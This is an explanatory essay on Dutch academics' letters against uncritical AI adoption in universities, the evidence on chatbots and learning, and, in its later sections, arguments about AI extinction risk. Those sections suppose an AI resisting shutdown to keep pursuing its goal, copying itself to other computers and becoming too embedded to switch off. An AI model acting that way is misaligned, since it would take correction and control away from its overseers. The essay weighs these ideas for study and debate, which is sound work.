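This argument doesn't depend on AI being bad. Someone who likes the chatbot in her word processor can still think her employer should have asked before it appeared there. The argument also supports a much weaker remedy than a ban, which is to leave the feature off by default and not punish anyone who never turns it on. *A reflection on generative AI and university*, an essay on the blog of the University of Groningen's University Council, takes roughly this position. Its author, who admits to being an active user of AI, thinks students with ethical concerns have every right to refuse it, just as nobody would make a vegetarian eat a steak in class.

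### Refusing AI, or refusing its uncritical use?

The titles of the letter and the paper contain the word "uncritical", which suggests that critical use would be fine. The letter's text is less clear. The authors take a stand "against the proliferation of so-called 'AI' technologies" in the first sentence, and say in the second that they cannot condone *uncritical* use. Egon Willighagen (2025) thought he wanted to sign the letter, but got stuck on its opening paragraphs several times.

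The position paper contains both ideas as well. The case for careful use is in its treatment of five principles from the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity, which the authors turn into conditions for using AI:

| Principle | What it requires of researchers who use AI |
|---|---|
| Honesty | They disclose their use and make no unfounded claims about what the technology can do |
| Scrupulousness | They use only products that somebody has specified well and validated for that scientific purpose |
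| Transparency | The technology is open source and other researchers can reproduce its results |
| Independence | AI companies' agendas don't bias the research, and researchers declare possible conflicts of interest |
| Responsibility | Their use harms no people, animals or environment and breaks no law |

These conditions would be pointless if the authors rejected all AI. Stephen Downes, a critic of the paper, also quotes the statement that universities' core values "should naturally constrain AI use in academia", which suggests that the authors expect some AI use to continue.

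The authors make their case for refusal in the closing lines, which Cognitive Bleed quotes in a reply, *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation*. They write that they and their students "can choose not to use these technologies". They compare this choice to giving up smoking, and want to combine it with a ban like those that removed smoking from public spaces.

Where the two ideas conflict, the text mostly supports refusal. For student assignments the letter calls for a ban, with no exception for thoughtful students. For the university's own software it calls for resistance. Only in research is there real room for use, and there the conditions are so strict that the best-known chatbots fail them, since their makers publish neither the code nor the trained models. A small open model that a linguist has tested for one task, such as sorting sentences by verb, might pass. Even some "open"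 models would not, because companies often use the word for systems whose training data they keep secret. (Mark Dingemanse, one of the letter's authors, has published research on this "open-washing".)

Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025) complains that the authors treat all use of AI as uncritical. This is a fair criticism of the closing lines, but less fair of the five principles. The reply lists the principles as tests that the authors think most current tools fail, but the principles also describe a kind of use the authors would accept. Other critics of the hype do not go as far. In *Emphasizing Deliberation and Critical Thinking in an AI Hype World* (2025), Katja Rogers of the University of Amsterdam prefers slow, deliberate use to a ban.

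### What if AGI is feasible after all?

The letter's demands barely depend on the Ingenia theorem. The case for them would be almost the same even if the theorem's critics were right and a company built AGI in 2030.

The complaint about consent would stay the same, but the requests about money and conflicts of interest would become more urgent, because the companies would be richer and more powerful and society would have a greater need for experts who don't depend on them. The requests about software would also become more urgent, since a university that can't switch off an email assistant today would hardly want to be unable to switch off a system as capable as its staff.

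The third demand comes closest to depending on the theorem, since it rests on the claim that AI technologies "do not have the advertised capacities". But that claim is about products on sale now, and anyone can check it by comparing a product with its advertisement. It could be true or false regardless of whether AGI is possible or how soon it might arrive.

Deskilling is the hardest case. If machines did all intellectual work better than people, a student might reasonably ask why she should spend three years learning to write. One answer is that people who can't follow an argument can't supervise a machine that produces arguments. Another is that a democracy needs citizens who think for themselves. Both are good answers about what people are for in such a world, but the letter doesn't discuss that possibility and gives neither answer.

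The theorem is about the claim that AGI is bound to arrive, while the position paper is about a separate claim, that universities are bound to adopt the products that exist. A university can decline a product however good it is, so rejecting the second claim doesn't require complexity theory.

### The letters about Microsoft and the cloud

A few months before the AI letter, Dutch academics had objected more generally to dependence on large technology companies. Jaap-Henk Hoepman, Bart Jacobs and Tamar Sharon started a petition at Radboud. Albert Meijer and José van Dijck adapted it in Utrecht as an *Open letter to the Executive University Board*, which they asked colleagues to sign by 16 April 2025. *Open brief over digitale autonomie van Nederlandse universiteiten* (van Dijck, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), a national version, followed on 8 May. It addressed all the university boards, the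 main research funder, the Royal Academy, the association of universities and SURF, through which Dutch universities share IT services. Hoepman co-wrote the Radboud petition, the national letter and the AI letter.

According to the Utrecht letter, nearly all of the university's office work runs on Microsoft 365. Logging in depends on connections across the Atlantic, and if the American government had them cut, teaching and research would stop at once. Storing the data on servers in Europe gives no legal protection, because the US CLOUD Act can oblige American companies to hand it over. The rectors of the Dutch universities warned about dependence on such companies in 2019, but almost all the universities then moved to those companies' cloud services.

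Meijer and van Dijck mention AI once, as an example. They write that new tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, built into basic office software, shape teaching and research and so affect academics' professional autonomy.

They admit that a university can't replace its systems overnight, and ask for an explicit goal of ending the dependence within three years. In the meantime, the university could run its own mail server and try Nextcloud, open-source software for storing and sharing files. The AI letter has no timetable or comparable list of first steps.

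The two campaigns overlap, but a university could easily satisfy one and not the other:

| What a university might do | The AI letter | The digital autonomy letters |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Microsoft 365 but switch off its chatbot | Grants the demand about software, at least in part | Leaves the dependence in place |
| Offer students an open language model on the university's own computers | Conflicts with the ban if they use it for assignments | Reduces the dependence |
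| Move email to the university's own server | Makes no difference | Is one of the steps they ask for |
| Ban chatbots in assignments | Is one of the demands | Makes no difference |

The autonomy letters also help explain the complaint about consent. A university that runs its email, documents and meetings on one company's software can't easily stop using it when an update adds a chatbot, and can turn the chatbot off only as long as the company allows it.

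## Does the evidence support the letters, and how did universities respond?

The *Open Letter* of June 2025 tells Dutch university boards that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning and deskill critical thought". Experiments support this for students who let a chatbot do their work. But in several randomised trials, students with a chatbot learned more than students without one. The evidence for keeping AI out of particular assignments is therefore stronger than the evidence for banning it from all of them. Some academics who sympathised with the letter also had reservations about the ban.

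### Better practice, worse exam

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the best-known experiments on the critics' side. It compared three ways of practising maths among nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, one group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks. Afterwards all the pupils took an exam without AI.

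| Group | Practice grades, compared with the control group | Exam grades, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The researchers wrote that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor more than doubled practice grades but did not change exam grades, so a teacher who saw only the practice grades would have greatly overestimated how much the class was learning.

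The loss was real but smaller than "17 percent" may suggest. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts it at 0.19 standard deviations, or about five points on a 100-point exam. The pupils took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the experiment can't show the effect of a year of such practice.

A trial at Harvard had a very different result. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues found that students learned more, and in less time, with an AI tutor than in physics classes where students solve problems together and an instructor gives feedback. The comparison is demanding because most physicists who study teaching think such classes work better than lectures. In a later conference abstract, Miller and Kestin describe learning gains "approaching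 a standard deviation", which is very large for education research.

However, the tutor was very different from a bare chatbot. According to the broadcaster KQED, Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for his own class and instructed it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The trial covered 194 students and two weeks of one course. It shows that a well-prepared AI tutor can teach some students very well, but it did not test what happens when a university simply buys everyone a chatbot licence.

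### An ordinary chatbot that helped

Contractor and Reyes found a gain with ordinary ChatGPT, so the results don't divide neatly into special tutors that help and ordinary chatbots that harm. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A random half could use AI. The students then took a test without AI, and came back a week later to take another test and write another essay, also without AI.

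On the first test, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later the gap was 3.9 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time, so the lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one. The immediate effect is also uncertain, because some students broke the rules during the first test, and more of them had been in the AI group. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

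The second essay bears on "critical thought" because students had to compare ideas and support an argument. Graders who didn't know which group each student had been in rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. That difference is also uncertain, but it doesn't support the idea that half an hour with a chatbot weakens a student's reasoning.

Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 other trials that compared students with and without AI on an unaided test. The table shows five of them, with Contractor and Reyes's own trial at the bottom. Effects are in standard deviations.

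| Who studied what | The AI they had | Effect on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-school pupils in Turkey, maths | Ordinary chatbot | −0.19 |
| The same experiment | Tutor that gave hints | −0.01 |
| University students in Munich, programming | ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| University students in Nottingham, Esperanto | ChatGPT | 0.04 |
| Pupils in Sierra Leone, maths | Google's Gemini, in half of the weekly lessons | 0.26 |
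| University students in Berlin, economics | Tutor based on the textbook | 0.34 |
| Middlebury students, an unfamiliar topic | ChatGPT | 0.28 |

The average across the 14 trials is a gain of 0.19, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The loss in Turkey happens to be the same size. Results vary widely, so citing only the Turkish result, or only the Harvard one, is selective.

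Programming looks less promising. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners and found an average gain of 0.14 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The exam rules explained much of the variation. In studies where students could use AI during the exam, the gain was 0.76. Where they couldn't, there was a loss of 0.06, also indistinguishable from zero. An exam that allows AI measures the student and the tool together, so a vendor would be wrong to quote the 0.76 gain as evidence of learning.

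How students use the tool seems to matter more than whether they have it. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which researchers steered learners towards hints, explanations or notes rather than finished answers, and unaided scores rose in four of them. In their own trial, the students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays on the first day, but a week later their advantage was gone. That group had only about six people, 9 percent of the roughly 70 students who used the ChatGPT accounts.

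### What students do at home

The Middlebury trial did not test whether students use AI to spend less time on their work, which is what many teachers worry about most. Everyone had the same 35 minutes and little else to do, so students with AI had no reason to finish early, whereas at home they can finish early and go out.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*) looked for this in records from ALEKS, an online maths platform that millions of American students use. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require dragging points and lines on a graph, which are much harder to give to a chatbot. If students had simply become faster or lazier after ChatGPT came out, both types should have changed.

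Over eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems, and the time high-school students spent fell by 31.3 percent. There was no detectable change for ten-year-olds. The gap between the two types of problem also didn't change in supervised placement tests, which makes it hard to argue that students had just got better at word problems.

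The researchers also examined what students remembered, using randomly chosen questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 60 percent right would get about 53 percent. The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. The researchers also did not follow the same students from their homework to the test, or observe anyone using AI. But with the same method, they found that the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 percent on unsupervised tests, and it is difficult to explain both results without chatbots.

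A study in China found far larger losses. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one county for up to 30 months. After pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and their time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams had dropped by 20 percent. Scores eventually fell by 24 percent on the high school entrance exam and by 18 percent on the university entrance exam.

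These numbers are suspiciously large. The 20 percent drop amounts to 1.4 standard deviations, which would take an average pupil to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over many subjects inflates the figure and that it is about half as large within a single subject. That is still 0.7 standard deviations, compared with a median effect of 0.10 in 747 randomised trials of educational programmes. Pupils also chose when to start using AI. One who was losing interest in school might have started using it *and* done worse in exams for the same reason, so part of the fall probably has causes other than AI.

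But the pattern within the data is harder to dismiss. About 81 percent of AI users finished their homework implausibly fast and scored well on it, as if a chatbot had done it. The losses were concentrated among these users. Those who spent as long on homework as other pupils also got similar exam results, and their earlier results had not been unusual.

So the laboratory and classroom findings don't really contradict each other. A chatbot often helps students learn more from the same amount of study, but many use it to study less, and they then learn less. The letter's concern about what students actually do is justified, but the evidence points to the skipped work as the cause rather than the software itself.

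There is also some direct evidence about deskilling. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. Participants performed better while they had AI help, but once it was removed, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. How long this effect lasts is a separate question, and an important one for a three-year degree.

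Teachers may also outsource too much to AI, though the letter's ban covers only students. FutureEd, an education research centre, describes a 2025 experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who worked on both this experiment and the earlier Turkish one, thinks teachers may be putting so little of their own input into AI-generated homework and lesson plans that the quality suffers.

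Nearly all of these studies used older systems. The Turkish pupils had GPT-4 and the Middlebury students had GPT-4o. Current models explain things better and can complete much longer assignments, so both the benefit to students and the temptation to let the model do the work have probably grown.

### Can a brain scan show that ChatGPT harms learning?

The evidence alone does not support the letters. The study that made the idea famous is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used scalp electrodes to record brain activity while people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. They reported the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group, whose members were also the worst at quoting their own essays. The researchers called the danger "cognitive debt".

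Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise several problems with the study. It had 54 participants, 18 in each group, and they calculate that it needed about 159. (Their figure assumes a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, where many researchers accept 80.) Only 18 people came back for the last session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Any claim about lasting effects depends on that session. For one result from it, the preprint's main text and discussion contradict each other on which group quoted more accurately.

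A more basic problem is that the measurements are hard to interpret. Kosmyna and colleagues counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, which doesn't measure how active a brain was overall. Weaker connections could reflect less thought, but also a change of strategy, shifting attention or boredom. Someone who lets a chatbot write a paragraph has less to do while it writes, so lower brain activity at that moment is no cause for alarm.

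Scans can show that people work differently with a chatbot. To find out whether they learn less, researchers have to take the chatbot away and test them, as Bastani and colleagues did. The poor quoting in Kosmyna's study is limited evidence about learning, because reciting a sentence is not the same as understanding an argument. The search-engine group also quoted about as well as the people with no tool, so the study doesn't show that every kind of help has this effect.

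### Who pays for the evidence?

In the article from Radboud University, Van Rooij warned that industry money could distort AI research as it had distorted tobacco research. To show that this has happened, someone would have to compare industry-funded and independent studies of the same question.

Research on learning allows a rough comparison of this kind. In the Sierra Leone trial, Google's own LearnLM team tested a Google product and found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes, funded by their college, found a gain of 0.28 with an OpenAI product. Kestin, Miller and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the Harvard trial, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, declares no competing interests. So positive results for AI tutors don't come only from people selling them.

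Commercial interests can also favour evidence against chatbots. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* has five authors, four of whom work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS. ALEKS loses its value when students paste its problems into ChatGPT, so the company might be happy to publish evidence that this harms them. The study's checks are unusually careful, so this is no reason to dismiss it, but readers should know about the connection, as they should about Google's role in Sierra Leone.

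The tobacco comparison also fails here. Independent research on smoking came to point overwhelmingly to harm, and the industry's money helped obscure that. Independent researchers have found that AI helps learning in some settings and harms it in others, so a university that rejected every company-backed study would still have mixed results.

The comparison still partly applies to the choice of research questions. A company can test a tutor in weekly lessons without studying what the same pupils do with a chatbot late at night. Strömberg and colleagues, who report no outside funding, studied something close to that and found much less favorable results.

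### The academics who answered back

On 12 July 2025, fifteen days after the critics' letter, someone posted an open letter in reply, "Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia", also addressed to the Dutch universities. In November 2025 it had one signature, from a researcher in Sausalito, California. It is therefore no evidence of a countermovement among Dutch academics, though the number of signatures on either letter doesn't determine whether its argument is good.

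Much of the reply repeats the original, including the demands for academic freedom and for discussion free from industry's conflicts of interest, and even the line that "reasoned resistance must always be an option". The main disagreement is about learning. The reply's author says the critics misunderstand cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory. People have always moved some of that load onto tools, for instance by taking notes, which frees them to think about something else.

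That is true of notes, but a student who takes notes still has to decide what matters. The experiments suggest that chatbots sometimes free students for harder thinking and sometimes let them avoid thinking at all.

The reply is more persuasive about disabled students. Its author wants universities to protect their right to accommodations that use neural networks, such as text-to-speech software. Some students can't complete an assignment without software that many people would call AI, so a university that adopted the critics' ban would need an exception for them. The claim that fear of AI is mainly an English-speaking attitude, which a ban would impose on students from Asia, is much weaker, because outsourcing homework can reduce learning as easily for a student from Seoul as for one from Nijmegen.

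In *AI Technologies in Academia* (August 2025), Egon Willighagen, a researcher at Maastricht University, explains why he hesitated over the letter. It doesn't define AI, and it accuses universities of violating the spirit of the EU AI Act, which he hadn't read. He started reading the Act and found an exemption for systems developed solely for scientific research. He concluded that the letter had to appeal to the law's spirit because the law itself doesn't apply to academia. That conclusion goes too far, because a commercial chatbot used in a first-year course wasn't built solely for research.

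He also couldn't accept the classroom ban as written, because he thinks it matters when and how students use AI. He would ban it wherever a written assignment is meant to measure what a student has learned. But he suspects the ban distracts from the deeper problem that essays written at home no longer measure this well. He remembers lecturers at Radboud who disliked such assignments long before chatbots, because they wanted to test knowledge and reasoning rather than the ability to write a narrative. He still ends by urging his readers to sign.

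### From the letters to the lecture hall

University boards received more than one letter in 2025. Margot van der Starre replied for Utrecht's Executive Board on 9 July to the one about dependence on American technology companies, according to the page of the *Open letter to the Executive University Board*. The reply came twelve days after the AI letter appeared, but it was not a response to that letter or a decision on chatbots in assignments.

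Universities have also given the AI critics a platform. Radboud's press office has repeatedly publicised their work. Leiden University held the February 2026 seminar on the paper by Guest and colleagues online and posted the recording. At Maastricht, Willighagen was pleasantly surprised by a thorough discussion of how and when to use AI, with non-use as the default, although he also says the university promotes AI uncritically. These examples show that a single university can contain both enthusiasts and sceptics, but they don't amount to accepting or refusing the letter's demands.

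The critics believe that most students and staff agree with them, and that the enthusiasm for AI comes from university leadership. A random-sample survey could test this, and any of the university boards could commission one fairly cheaply.

Individual lecturers can set their own rules without waiting for a board. A cosmologist at Maynooth University in Ireland, who signed the Dutch letter, describes his in *On the Uncritical Adoption of “AI” in Academia*. Only supervised work counts towards a grade, so his students sit four tests in class and a written exam, without phones or laptops. For exercises that don't count, they may check their answers with ChatGPT if they think it helps. A reader of his blog replied that AI can offer something like the personal teaching the two of them had at Oxford or Cambridge, which most universities can't afford. The cosmologist had no objection, as long as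 students then show, without AI, what they have learned.

Another reader described nearly the opposite experiment, in which each student thought up a question, put it to two language models, criticised their answers and wrote a better one. Students passed if the class agreed that their answer was better. The letter's ban would rule out this kind of critical exercise.

The Maynooth rules fit the evidence well in one respect. In the ALEKS data, the signs of AI use disappeared under supervision, so a supervised exam still measures the student. But it doesn't make students do their homework. The Chinese pupils knew that closed-book exams would decide which high school or university they could attend, and most of the AI users among them apparently still had AI do their homework. If university students behave the same way, lecturers will have to supervise some of the practice as well as the exams.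 That takes teaching hours, which is presumably why it is less attractive than a ban or a chatbot licence.

### A council instead of a ban

In January 2026 another group of Dutch academics petitioned Rianne Letschert, the politician leading the talks to form a new government. The group included Marleen Huysman, who studies digital innovation at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam. VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026) reports that more than fifty professors and AI experts signed, including the head of the university's computer science department and Frank van Harmelen, a professor of artificial intelligence.

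They wanted the coalition agreement to include a permanent council, with a basis in law, that would advise the government on AI legislation and policy. They said that Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Belgium already had central advisory bodies for AI, and that the Dutch parliament had passed motions calling for one. The council could start with three subjects:

- "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new products within legal limits
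- Dutch independence in technology
- the effects of AI on courts, health care and education

The petitioners start from different assumptions than the critics. They want the Netherlands to realise the opportunities of AI fully while managing the risks, and their proposal doesn't require anyone to believe that the technology is mostly hype. They think AI is already changing society and want the government to have better advice about it. Van Rooij and Guest would probably see this as accepting the industry's claim that AI is inevitable. But a minister who has to decide about AI in hospitals next year needs advice whether or not that claim is true.

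The two groups have some common ground, though. Huysman co-wrote the national letter on digital autonomy with van Dijck and colleagues, including Jaap-Henk Hoepman, who also co-wrote the AI letter. The petitioners share the worry about conflicts of interest. Their council would work closely with industry, but no company would get a seat on it. That rule wouldn't exclude a professor whose research one of those companies funds, however, which is the kind of conflict criticised in the AI letter.

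## Do these critiques weaken the case that AI could cause extinction?

These critiques weaken the case only slightly. If AGI is infeasible, one route to extinction becomes less likely, but an AI system could be dangerous without behaving like a person, and people could misuse much narrower systems. The campaign against AI products in universities does not affect the case. Neither does the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, because a risk can be real whether or not it deserves the attention it gets.

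### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two ways AI could wipe people out. People might do it with AI's help, deliberately or by accident, or an AI system might do it in pursuit of its own goals. The literature is mostly about systems with goals of their own, and that argument has three premises:

- Capability: AI systems will exceed people at the abilities that confer power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and scientific research.
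- Aims: such a system may pursue aims that people don't share.
- Control: people may be unable to correct it or switch it off.

If all three premises are true, AI could cause extinction, but it won't necessarily do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that none of the premises requires a conscious machine.

The usual argument for the aims premise is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat. The control premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible has no aim of harming people, but it can't win any games once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more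 computers.

Some people make a stronger argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and in 14 of them, from 12 speakers, a superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity. One step in this reasoning is that most possible goals leave no place for humans. That step has the same weakness as the Ingenia theorem. Developers don't pick goals at random, so what most possible goals are like doesn't show which goals training will produce. The premise that a system *may* have the wrong goals doesn't depend on this step.

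The critiques touch different parts of the argument:

| Critique | Premise it touches |
|---|---|
| AGI is infeasible | Capability |
| Present AI systems are decoys | Capability, and in a different way aims |
| People can monitor AI systems and cut them off | Control |
| Talk of extinction is a distraction | None |
| Universities should resist AI products | None |

The decoy claim partly supports the case that AI could cause extinction, because it gives a reason to take the aims premise seriously. If AI systems only look human-like, people may trust one because it sounds like them and later find that it acts in ways nobody expected.

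### Dangerous without being human-like

If Guerzhoy is wrong and the theorem does apply to the behaviour of real people, then no feasible method could produce a program that behaves as they do. But the capability premise is about what a system can achieve, and a system can achieve a great deal using methods no human would use.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, who now warns about AI's dangers, makes this distinction in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He accepts that AI systems lack "true" intelligence if that means human-like intelligence, but thinks this is irrelevant to what they can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being human-level, general or superintelligent.

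Bengio thinks an AI that matched the best people at AI research might be enough to create a risk of extinction. A company that trained one could run hundreds of thousands of copies day and night to work on better systems with the abilities the first one lacked.

The Radboud group could reply that a system like this is narrow, and that generality is the hard part. In their example, a person can play chess, work out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the episode in a novel. A program can find flaws in a power station's software without that generality. But a system that took control permanently, while people tried to stop it, would have to deal with many situations nobody had prepared it for. The infeasibility critique therefore gives some reason to doubt that AI could take over, provided the theorem applies to people.

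The criticism of AGI claims does almost nothing to weaken the argument that people could misuse AI, because misuse doesn't require a human-like system. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and others took an AI system for designing medicines and used it to design chemical weapons instead. It produced thousands of possible weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known one.

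Chemical weapons can't kill everyone, though, and to cause extinction even an engineered pathogen would have to reach the most isolated people on Earth. It is easier to see how misuse of narrow systems could cause mass death than how it could cause extinction. Bengio adds that human attackers have a reason to hold back, because a pathogen might kill them too, while an AI system with the goal of eliminating people would have no such reason.

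### Does the theorem cover every method?

Van Rooij and colleagues answer the suggestion that some other technique might succeed by noting that Dr. Ingenia is "free to use any means or methods", including ones that aren't machine learning. This seems to cover every possible route to powerful AI.

Training on checkable rewards, which developers now use alongside training on human text, is one test case for the reply. The system attempts a problem many times, and a program, such as Lean for mathematical proofs, checks each attempt. If 3 of 1,000 attempts pass, the training procedure adjusts the system's settings to make attempts like those three more likely, and perhaps 10 pass in the next round. Nobody has to show the system how a person would solve the problem.

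The theorem lets Dr. Ingenia use any method, but her goal must be to produce behaviours that a human might display. Training on checkable rewards has a different goal. A correct proof that no person would ever write gets the full reward in such training, but counts as a failure in AI-by-Learning. So the theorem covers every method of imitating people, but not methods of getting right answers.

The group could prove a similar theorem about rewards, using a system that is rewarded whenever it correctly predicts one of Hirahara's scrambled bits. A method that could efficiently learn a short program for *every* checkable task would then solve an NP-hard problem, so there is no such method. But like the original theorem, this one would show only that some checkable tasks are infeasible to learn, not that mathematics, programming or hacking is among them.

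Such training worked for the game of Go. Bengio mentions AlphaGo, a program that plans better than people within the game, although its makers had to give it the rules. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained only by playing itself and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Some abilities that confer power are easy to check, since an attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't. Others are much harder to check, since it may take ten years to learn whether a diplomatic strategy was wise, and nobody can run it a thousand times. This is a real reason to doubt that checkable rewards will be enough for the capability premise, but it comes from the nature of the tasks, not from the theorem.

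Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a newer and broader impossibility argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that AGI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems that no model can capture. They also think that no achievable model could cope with open-ended environments, where the past is a poor guide to the future. If they were right about this, it would count against systems unlike humans too. But people act in such environments every day without an accurate model of them, so it's unclear why a machine would need one.

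### How much should a possible proof change the odds?

Someone who isn't sure whether an impossibility proof is right can still take it into account. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula. Let X be the event in question and A the claim that the argument against it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a woman gives AGI a 50 percent chance by some date, and then hears of a proof that rules it out. She gives 10 percent credence to the proof, meaning she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is right and applies to the real world. Her new estimate is

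0 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45

or 45 percent. (This assumes that her original 50 percent left the proof out of account. Otherwise she would be counting it twice.)

The next table repeats the calculation for people who are more confident in the proof. The last column is based on a 10 percent chance that AGI, if built, would cause extinction, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Credence in the proof | Chance of AGI by the date | Chance of extinction by this route |
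|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 45% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Even someone who is 99 percent sure of the proof is left with a 1 in 2,000 chance that AI will cause extinction. Governments fund searches for asteroids, although Ord and colleagues put the yearly chance of a large impact at about one in a billion.

To decide how much credence a proof deserves, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at its background theory, its model of the world and its calculations. For the Ingenia theorem, a reader might be 95 percent sure of the assumption about NP-hard problems and 99 percent sure that the proof contains no slip. The weak part is the model, because the proof treats human behaviour as if it could be any pattern at all. If the reader gives the model 10 percent, the total is

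0.95 × 0.10 × 0.99 ≈ 0.094

or about 9 percent. Given Guerzhoy's objection, that is generous.

Several independent proofs would lower the estimate further. If the woman also gave Landgrebe and Smith's proof a 10 percent chance of being right, her estimate would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 × 50, or 40.5 percent. But the proofs may share a mistake, such as assuming that a powerful machine has to reproduce human intelligence. If they do, the second proof should lower her estimate less.

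The calculation also shows why "AGI will not happen" doesn't follow from "AGI is not inevitable". Calling something inevitable means giving it a probability of 100 percent, or very nearly. Refuting that leaves every lower probability open, including 95 percent. A discovery doesn't need a procedure that is bound to succeed. Alexander Fleming had no such procedure for finding an antibiotic when he discovered penicillin in 1928.

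In a press release that ScienceBlog carried, Guest also said there will "never be enough computing power" to create AGI with machine learning. But that forecast depends on applying the theorem to human behaviour, which is where the proof has its gap.

### Can people just switch it off?

The signatories of the *Vrij Nederland* letter challenge the control premise by saying that people can monitor and cut off the software and networks an AI system depends on. Blake Richards and three co-authors argue similarly in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which lists checkpoints on any path to extinction. In their view, a superintelligent system would at first need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which people would notice themselves building.

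Swoboda and colleagues agree that there are checkpoints but doubt that the later ones would work. Once a superintelligence existed, it could copy itself to other computers, or become so essential to banks and power grids that switching it off would itself be a disaster. The best checkpoint comes before anyone builds it, but that one works only if developers recognise that the next system is dangerous and all of them hold back. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no leading AI company joined.

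Their reply about the later checkpoints is slightly too easy, because a superintelligence that is by definition better than people at planning and persuasion would unsurprisingly win. A system that was brilliant at hacking but couldn't replace its own broken chips would be in a much weaker position, and people might well stop it. The control premise therefore depends a lot on how uneven the system's abilities are, and it is less secure than the argument's supporters tend to suggest.

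Swoboda and colleagues also discuss the view that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as greed, carelessness or believing the hype, so society should tackle those failings and needn't spend much on studying superintelligence. They reply that somebody has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which careless decisions would matter most.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

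The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made this argument, urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks why people shouldn't care about both present harms and extinction risk.

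Swoboda and colleagues break the argument down into four effects that talk of extinction supposedly has:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate about policy.
- It helps companies steer that debate towards the future.
- It leads politicians to make laws for future AI and neglect the present.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Among politicians, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks.

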